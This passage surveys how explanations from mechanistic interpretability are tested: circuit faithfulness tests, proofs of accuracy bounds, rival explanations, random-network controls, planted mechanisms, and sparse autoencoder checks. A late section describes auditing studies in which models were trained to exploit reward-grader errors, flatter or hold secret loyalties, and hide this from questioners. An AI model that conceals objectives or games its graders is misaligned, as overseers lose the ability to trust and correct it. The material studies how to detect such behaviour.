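- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε. With ε = 0.1, the circuit may come out ahead on anything from 40% to 60% of prompts.
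- Independence: when the circuit is ablated, the score of the remaining network is statistically independent of the intact model's score. If the two scores still rise and fall together, some of the information needed for the task lies outside the circuit.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant connection would. Nobody knows in advance which connections are irrelevant, so the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from one of them. The null hypothesis is that the effect of removing a real connection is larger more than 90% of the time. A circuit fails if the test rejects this for even one connection, after a correction for the number of connections tested.

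The null hypothesis in each case is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject that hypothesis.

The researchers tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, built into small transformers by Tracr, a tool that converts a program into network weights. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are the letter x. The other four came from published studies of trained models. They were the circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and induction, and one that predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the written description of a Python function.

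| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures refute the strict claim that the IOI circuit does the whole task and contains nothing unnecessary, but they don't show that the circuit is worthless. Shi and colleagues found it significantly more faithful than random circuits that contain 90% of the model's connections. They could also remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

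The passes need more caution than the failures. Failing to reject a null hypothesis can mean that the circuit is good or that the sample was too small to reveal a problem. Suppose the model beats a circuit on 70% of prompts, well outside the permitted range. With 20 prompts, a binomial test at the 5% level would reject equivalence only if one side won at least 17 times, which would happen about 11% of the time, so this inadequate circuit would pass about 89% of the time. With 1,000 prompts it would almost certainly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

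One remedy is to assume that a circuit fails the test unless there is enough evidence that it passes. In one comparison with random circuits, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than at most 90% of them. A small sample then makes the candidate more likely to fail, so an analyst gains nothing by collecting less data.

Even with plenty of data, the equivalence test measures only how often the circuit outscores the full model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 5 points above the model on half the prompts and 5 points below it on the other half would pass, while one that scores 0.01 below it on every prompt would fail. None of the three tests checks the roles assigned to the components, so swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads would not change any of the results.

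### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover every input, not just the sample covered by a statistical test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. The team trained 151 models to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

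According to this explanation, the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The simplest proof ignores this explanation, runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses the explanation can take shortcuts. If some part of the model is unimportant according to the explanation, the proof assumes that the part always takes the most harmful value it could, rather than calculating what it does on each input. This lowers the bound on accuracy only slightly if the part really is unimportant. If the explanation is wrong, the bound falls further but remains true.

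Researchers score the result by tightness, the proven bound divided by the true accuracy, and by the length of the proof, measured in operations. These are average bounds for the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation to avoid considering numbers three at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
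| Also use cheaper approximations for attention and for the path that bypasses the head | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This would seem unlikely if the explanation had nothing to do with the model.

The bound guarantees that a model with these exact weights has at least the stated accuracy, averaged over every possible sequence. Unlike a faithfulness score, it doesn't depend on a sample of prompts or a choice of ablation. But a proof that checks every sequence gives a perfect bound without showing how the model works. A bound is evidence for an explanation only if it is tight and its proof is short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly treat tightness as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and proof length as a measure of its simplicity.

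Even a short proof with a tight bound doesn't settle every detail. To prove that the head copies numbers, Gross and colleagues multiply four matrices and inspect the product. They found no way to do this with less computation, and they suspect that they don't understand the parts of the proof they couldn't shorten. The proof establishes that the product copies numbers, but it is compatible with any account of how the separate matrices produce this result.

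A low bound is also ambiguous, because a correct explanation can produce one. Small unexplained effects tend to cancel in a real network, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up. Ten effects of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 3, but in the worst case they add up to 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became useless. The bound also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Splitting certain sums in a better way raised one bound from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation.

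Researchers have since proved bounds for transformers trained on modular addition and on more general group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. People had written all of these proofs by hand, which was the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

### Two routes to the same output

The tests so far can reject a poor explanation, but several different explanations may pass the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

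The possible circuits are the empty circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To run a circuit, we set every node outside it to 0. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit's output differs from the model's, assuming X is 1 on half of them. When an experiment changes a node outside a circuit, that circuit's prediction stays the same.

| Circuit | No intervention | Set A to 0 | Set A to 1 | Set B to 0 | Set B to 1 |
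|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| {A} | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {B} | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column measures ordinary faithfulness, and three circuits score perfectly on it. A preference for small circuits can't choose between {A} and {B}, because they are the same size. Nor can any other criterion that treats the two nodes alike, because exchanging A and B leaves the model unchanged. The preference also wrongly eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that survives the interventions in the other columns.

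This example also exposes weaknesses in Shi and colleagues' tests. Removing one node from {A, B} changes nothing, so the minimality test rejects the right circuit. The independence test can pass {A}, which it should reject because B still does the task without A. If the score records only whether an answer is right, the intact model and the remaining network both score 1 on every input, and two constants are statistically independent.

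Two other methods correctly favor {A, B} over {A}. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion rejects {A}, because removing A disables the circuit but not the model. Their version of minimality accepts {A, B}, because it allows the researcher to remove B before testing A. The other method is a worst-case proof. If we know only that A copies X, we must assume that B could be 1 when X is 0, so we can prove only 50% accuracy, compared with 100% if we know that both nodes copy X.

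In practice, it is hard to know which interventions to try. This model has only two nodes, and we know they are redundant. In a large network, redundant routes may be active only in some contexts, and according to *Dead Salmons*, finding interventions that separate them is an open problem.

### Counting survivors in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations that partial oracles let through, using trained networks they kept small enough to search extensively. One network computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

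They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations. This gave 45,543 readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can be read as computing different functions, depending on which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as true, and AND if the threshold is 1.5.

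The team also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match had to hold under interventions, meaning that swapping activations between inputs had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions of this kind were enough to separate the circuits in the example with A and B, but here they left many rival explanations.

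The number of surviving explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates.

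These counts exaggerate the number of substantially different mechanisms. Two circuits count separately even if one is the other plus an extra connection. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so a perfect score on it isn't a severe test. But some conflicts are real, because two different algorithms can't both be the one the network carries out.

It is less clear whether the problem extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers, though those layers had only three neurons each. They accept that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

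### Mappings that do the work themselves

The number of rival explanations that pass also depends on how flexibly an explanation may connect an algorithm to a network. In causal abstraction, researchers specify an alignment map, which converts the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

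Researchers usually allow only linear maps, so that each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a few directions in the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that some activation in each layer can produce any required output, and that the network's parts can be arranged in the same order as the algorithm's steps.

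Informally, this is plausible because if an activation still identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from it and, after a swap, return an activation that produces the predicted answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, while the network does little more than preserve the input's identity.

The researchers tested this on IOI with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With a nonlinear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

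The linear restriction therefore makes the test much harder to pass. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled reason to require it, because there is evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. Allowing only linear maps may lead a researcher to reject a true explanation, but if any map is allowed, the test can't rule out false ones.

Testing on new kinds of input partly solves this problem. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. The learned map for IOI did badly when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. A score of 100% on familiar names is therefore weak evidence, and repeating the test with unfamiliar names would be an easy way to rule out some of the rival explanations that passed.

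### Neuron groups in language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) extends the question of uniqueness to pretrained language models. The study takes groups of 12 neurons that affect an answer and tests all 4,096 subsets of each group, but it doesn't attempt to enumerate whole circuits.

The questions require two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba) to the correct one. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

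The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Cases with two separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

This refutes the claim that those 12 neurons are an indivisible unit, but it doesn't mean that each model contains two rival mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits and each of four neurons can reduce the lead by 1.1. Two separate pairs can then each change the answer, although all four neurons may belong to one mechanism. The results fit this account fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits but in only 4 of 13 with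 a larger lead, although Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data.

Another experiment in the study shows more clearly how a false explanation can survive several tests. Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal hurt its performance. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, which was similar on reworded questions and on ten new ones. Someone could easily conclude, wrongly, that these neurons store knowledge about capitals.

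Yet replacing their activations with values from questions about other countries had little effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they couldn't have carried much information about any particular country. Zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the model depends on for some other reason. The false explanation passed four tests, but failing the resampling test was enough to reject it.

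The study considers only 12 neurons at a time, chosen mainly because they matter individually, and intervenes only at the last token of the prompt. It could therefore miss other sufficient groups outside those 12, or computation at earlier tokens that the model depends on.

### One true mechanism or a class of equivalent ones

These results could mean that the search for a network's one true mechanism is hopeless. If thousands of incompatible explanations pass the best available tests, a researcher who publishes one of them has made an arbitrary choice. We would then expect different settings to lead to incompatible statements about the same model, as Mahale found. *Dead Salmons* adds that even someone who believes in one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

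But further tests may still identify an explanation that the current ones can't. In the example with A and B, a few more interventions reduced the three remaining explanations to one. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if no feasible experiment would distinguish the rivals, and neither Méloux and colleagues' counts nor Yavuz's establish that. Sutter and colleagues' theorem comes closer, but only for explanations with unrestricted maps.

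More optimistically, the surviving explanations may be equivalent for practical purposes. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use both without having to decide which is true.

Researchers can also study such a class without choosing a member. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an interpretation without identifying that interpretation. They create variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether comparing internal activations can distinguish the two sets. If it can't, the score is close to 1. They tried this on 600 small models that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Some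 sort the list and others count its entries. The score averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting models, and 0.43 between models that sort in different ways. On IOI, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families.

The optimistic reading holds only for questions to which all the surviving explanations give the same answer. {A}, {B} and {A, B} all correctly predict that the output equals X, but they differ on what happens if A stops working. A developer who wanted to remove the behaviour and trusted {A} would disable A and find that nothing had changed. *Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report the whole class of survivors rather than one member. Listing the questions on which the members differ would also help, since nobody should rely on those predictions yet.

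### Choosing tests that an explanation will pass

An analyst can exploit a partial oracle by leaving out the tests that an explanation fails. In the table for A and B, the circuit {A} passes with no intervention, with A set to 1, and with B set to 0. An analyst could accurately report three passes out of three for this wrong explanation by omitting the two interventions that {A} fails.

Leaving out a test can't shrink the set of surviving explanations and may enlarge it, so a selective report makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Leaving out candidates can mislead in the same way. If the analyst considers only {A} and the empty circuit, {A} is the only survivor, and the tests appear to have identified the mechanism. The other methods in this section can also be misused. An analyst could run the equivalence test on 20 prompts, report a proven bound without the length of the proof, or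 make an alignment map more flexible until it scores 100%.

*Dead Salmons* concedes that analysts using its framework can still choose tests and candidates that favour a preferred explanation. The framework requires them to declare these choices so that readers can treat them as assumptions. But readers can't tell from a list of declared tests alone how many false explanations would pass them.

Mutation analysis could supply that number. The analyst would write down some deliberately false explanations before testing the proposed one, then report what share of the false ones the tests reject. The model with two routes has three wrong circuits. The ordinary faithfulness test rejects only the empty one, for a score of 33%. The selective analyst's three tests also reject {B}, which raises the score to 67%, and adding the test that sets A to 0 raises it to 100%. A reader who saw the 67% would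 know that a pass didn't exclude every rival.

The score depends on which false explanations the analyst includes, and absurd ones would inflate it. Software testers limit this choice by generating faults by fixed rules. Rules for circuits could include replacing one head with another from the same layer or swapping the descriptions of what two groups of heads do. Swapping these descriptions leaves a circuit's faithfulness score unchanged, so an analyst who ran only faithfulness tests would have to report rejecting none of the false explanations made this way.

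## Checking the test on planted mechanisms and random networks

A test that rejects every explanation would have a perfect mutation score, so researchers also need to know how often it accepts correct explanations. Suppose a test accepts 18 of 20 explanations known to be correct and 4 of 20 known to be wrong. By Bayes' rule, a pass then multiplies the odds that an explanation is correct by (18/20) / (4/20) = 4.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 82%.

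To measure these rates, researchers need explanations they already know to be right or wrong. They can get right ones by building a mechanism into a network, and wrong ones by altering a right explanation or running the same analysis on a network that doesn't have the mechanism.

### Altering one part of a correct description

Software testers call deliberately faulty versions of a program mutants. A test kills a mutant if it detects the fault, so each surviving mutant is a fault the tests would miss. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, contrasts this method with coverage, the usual measure of a set of tests, which records which lines of code ran but not whether the tests checked what those lines did. Interpretability research can have the same gap, since researchers can ablate every head in a circuit without testing any claim about what the heads do.

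The two-layer transformer frac_prevs, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, is a convenient example. At each position it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, so for "x a x x" it gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Its circuit consists of a first-layer MLP, which marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, and a second-layer head, which averages the marks up to the current position.

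The table alters one part of this description at a time and works out how four tests would respond, in an idealised version of the network:

- Circuit alone: ablate everything outside the named parts and compare the outputs with the model's.
- Short prompts: use the description to predict the model's outputs on prompts of up to three tokens.
- Long prompts: do the same on longer prompts.
- MLP output: compare what the MLP writes for "a" with what it writes for "b".

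| Altered description | Circuit alone | Short prompts | Long prompts | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a different head in the second layer | Killed | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The MLP marks every token except x | Survives | Killed | Killed | Survives |
| The head averages only the last three marks | Survives | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| The MLP passes on each token's identity, and the head picks out the x's and averages | Survives | Survives | Survives | Killed |

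The first test, ordinary circuit faithfulness, kills one mutant in four. All four tests together kill every mutant, and each accepts the correct description. The last mutant is the hardest to kill because it gives the right output for every prompt and misplaces only the step that detects x.

Some alterations don't make a description false, and the tests shouldn't be faulted for passing them. "The head adds up the marks and divides by the number of tokens" describes the same calculation in other words. In a large network, it can be hard to tell whether an altered description is false. If it names a backup head in place of a name mover head, for example, it may be partly right.

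Researchers can check scores in a similar way. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), by Anna Hedström and colleagues, presents MetaQuantus, which checks the metrics used to grade feature attributions. A reliable metric's scores should stay similar when MetaQuantus makes small changes to the input or the model, and should differ when it makes disruptive ones. The disruptive changes catch a metric that always returns the same score. As with metamorphic relations, the result depends on someone deciding correctly which changes are harmless.

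### Networks built around a known algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) presents the compiler behind the two synthetic circuits that Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested. It builds transformers from programs in RASP, a language for the kinds of calculation that transformers can do. Because researchers have the program, they know what each part of the network is for and can compare an explanation with the program.

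However, compiled networks look unlike trained ones. Sun and Toneva note that compiled networks often have more layers than they need, which makes the residual stream much wider than usual. Their attention is also "hard", meaning a head either selects a position or ignores it.

*InterpBench* (2024) presents 86 more realistic models. For most of them, the researchers trained an ordinary transformer to work in the same way as a compiled one, roughly as follows:

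1. Take two inputs, run the compiled network on the first, but give one component its activation from the second. Record the output.
2. Make the matching swap in the network being trained, and adjust its weights so that it gives the same output.
3. Swap the activation of a component that isn't supposed to be in the circuit, and adjust the weights so that this makes no difference.

Training continued until the network responded correctly to every swap on the validation data. One of the models carries out a simplified version of the IOI circuit. This model has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 numbers, so it is much smaller than GPT-2 small.

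Planting a mechanism in this way often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried it with 30 further programs. In 21 cases the trained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight usable models.

Making the networks more realistic also makes their mechanisms less certain. We know how a Tracr network works because a compiler set its weights. The main evidence for an InterpBench mechanism is that the network passed many activation swaps, so the benchmark is less suitable for checking whether swapping activations is a good test.

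### An agent explains circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduced AgenticInterpBench in June 2026. The benchmark tests whether an agent can explain a circuit, whereas most benchmarks of this kind test whether a method can find one. It uses 84 InterpBench models and leaves out the two based on IOI, because an agent might remember published findings about that circuit. The paper traces each of the 163 components back to the original program, gives it one of five role labels, and briefly describes what it does.

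The researchers gave their agent, HYVE, the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, and tested it with four different underlying language models. Descriptions scored 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

| Language model | Correct role labels | Average description score | Tasks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
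| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because the most common label applies to 72 of the 163 components and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. With Qwen, HYVE usually chose the right label but rarely described correctly what the component did.

These scores partly reflect how good HYVE's experiments are. With the stronger models, most first guesses fitted the observations. The failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed, or hypotheses that HYVE never resolved. The scores combine these failures with false passes, so they don't show how often HYVE's experiments supported a wrong explanation.

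The researchers also tried HYVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. With Claude, it explained eight of the ten components correctly. With GPT-5.4, it explained six correctly and three partly. Nobody planted this circuit, so the explanations were judged against what people have concluded about it, which could also be wrong.

### Why tidy circuits may not be representative

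The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have 1.94 components on average and at most ten, compared with 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Two components can interact in only a few ways, and an explainer can test most of them.

Training for InterpBench penalises any effect from outside the intended circuit, so it discourages redundancy, such as the backup routes that make GPT-2 small hard to study. A test that gives wrong results when a model has backup heads could therefore do well on InterpBench and badly on a real language model.

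Geng and colleagues ran experiments close to mutation testing, comparing edited circuits with the original in ten InterpBench models. Under resampling ablation, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of pairs. Zero ablation did far worse in some models. In one, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of pairs, and in those pairs that circuit matched the model's answers about 61 percentage points less often than the other. The original circuit matched 99.9% of the answers, so the score was plainly ranking damaged circuits above the right one.

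The error rates were higher still in pretrained language models. These are the figures for pairs of circuits that search methods found:

| Ablation | InterpBench models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The two groups also differ in their tasks and in the circuits compared, so we can't attribute the whole gap to natural training. But the InterpBench rates would have been too optimistic as estimates for language models. Planted mechanisms are better for exposing a bad test than for certifying a good one, because we have little reason to trust a test on hard circuits if it fails on an easy one. The tests of causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs were useful in this way.

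### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner had recorded so many small regions that some appeared to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the network and found many nominally significant correlations between activation patterns and whether a review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the first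 result. The probe's success needs a different remedy, because a random network's activations do carry information about sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with chance. The researcher computes a score T for the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

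If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on three tasks:

- Sentiment: probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks.
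- Parts of speech: only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- Geography: the researchers probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. They kept its trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% survived to the end of the random layers. The trained network's final layers did significantly better.

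A researcher who compared the sentiment probes only with chance might have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment in every layer. The probes are no evidence for that conclusion, although these results don't disprove it.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each one, they trained autoencoders on the trained model, the model before training, and versions with new random weights of the same average size and spread. In another control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so no word had a consistent representation.

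A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder and used the label to judge which words should activate the feature. The labels worked about as well for random transformers as for trained ones, and much better than for the control with random inputs. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for random and trained transformers. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random transformer predicts text very badly with or without the autoencoder.

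The features from trained and random transformers did differ. Those from random transformers mostly responded to one word or a few. For example, a feature in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers". In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Some of these broader features still had accurate labels, which almost never happened in random models. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average label score can't show that autoencoders have learned something from a trained model, not that they have learned nothing.

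Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed this up with a positive and a negative control. For the positive control, they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were mainly the common ones. The autoencoders therefore reconstructed the activations well while missing most of the features, even though these features were independent of one another and in that respect simpler than real ones.

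The negative control used autoencoders trained on a normal language model, Gemma-2-2B, with some parts kept random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version came close to a fully trained autoencoder on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and label accuracy (0.88 against 0.90), and did as well or better on RAVEL, the fact-editing test. Matryoshka autoencoders' good results on RAVEL are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that these autoencoders find the model's own features.

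The directions described as "close to random" could still change during training, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction could be 0.8r + 0.6v, where r is random and v is a learned direction perpendicular to it, so 36% of its squared length could come from learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so both measures do respond to learning. Accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature hardly changed, at 0.70 for both versions in one setting.

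Some analyses pass a random-network control easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 readable features among the individual dimensions of a model's activations. None reached the threshold in randomly initialised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in a randomly initialised Mistral 7B.

### What beating a random network establishes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes its test as a low bar. A random network can't do IOI, so the published circuit would almost certainly score higher than anything found in 100 random networks, which gives a p-value of 1/101. It would get the same p-value if someone swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. The comparison can show that a result depends on training, but it can't rule out most false explanations of a trained network, because they depend on training too.

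Failing the comparison is also ambiguous, because a random network can carry real information. Suppose the activations are Dz, where z lists the strengths of some features and D contains their directions. A random layer that multiplies them by a matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues give this as one possible reason for their results. The label "responds to 'trainers'" may then be true of a random network, but that would not show that the model learned the feature in training or uses it for anything.

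A stricter control changes less of the network, or changes only what the explanation is about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising a single block of layers, or using a copy of the network from partway through training. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes two controls for the claim that a certain direction in the activations represents which answer option a cue points to. The first shuffles the options and fits a direction with the same procedure, to check whether the procedure alone would produce the effect. The second draws a random direction that matches the typical spread of the activations, to check whether any such direction would change the answer. Passing both controls rules out two specific alternative explanations, which is more informative than finding that a random network scores lower.

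### Looking for a behaviour that someone planted

Researchers can also get a known answer by planting a behaviour instead of a mechanism. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that grade models' answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

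Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this into a benchmark of 56 models, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

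The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. This tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and one method of steering the activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

These results also depend on how the behaviour got into the model. The five tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, success was about 34% with or without these tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures tools by how much they help an agent predict a model's behaviour, cautions that nobody knows whether gains on planted behaviours carry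 over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### False but useful, true but useless

Audits like these fit Shlegeris's recommendation to judge interpretability techniques by downstream performance. A persuasive explanation gets no credit unless it helps someone find the planted behaviour, which makes these audits useful for choosing an auditing tool.

Downstream performance is a poor test of whether an explanation is true, because a false account can be useful. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The signal was about 16 standard deviations beyond the normal variation between training runs. It was just as strong when random directions replaced the autoencoder's learned features. The detector works, but it would be wrong to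 explain its success by the learned features. The paper tried only one set of random directions, so it doesn't claim that every set would work.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence about the hidden behaviour but still didn't help the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, sometimes couldn't separate the evidence from noise, and sometimes saw the evidence but didn't work out what it meant. A low success rate could therefore be due to the agent, even when the tool's evidence is accurate.

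Tests of usefulness also need a negative control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false discoveries if nobody compares the results with a suitable null. If an auditor does better with a list of autoencoder features, the natural comparison is an auditor with a list of features from random directions. An advantage over the random list would be some evidence that the learned features are informative, whereas an advantage over no list might come from having more prompts to think about.

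### Fitting a benchmark whose answers are public

All of these controls lose value as people adapt their methods to them. Suppose a researcher tries 50 versions of a search method on eight circuits with published answers, and each version has a 50% chance of finding any given circuit. If the results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one version finds seven or more. The researcher could report that version in good faith, but on average it would find only four of the next eight.

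In Otterson's study, the same process is intentional. A language model wrote tests for a program, then in a second role was given the mutants that had survived and wrote new tests to kill them. The new tests killed 78% of them on average. This is a sensible way to improve a set of tests, but the improved score on those mutants no longer estimates how many other faults the tests would catch. Similarly, if an analyst refined a test until it rejected a published list of false explanations, its score on that list would no longer estimate how many other false explanations it would reject.

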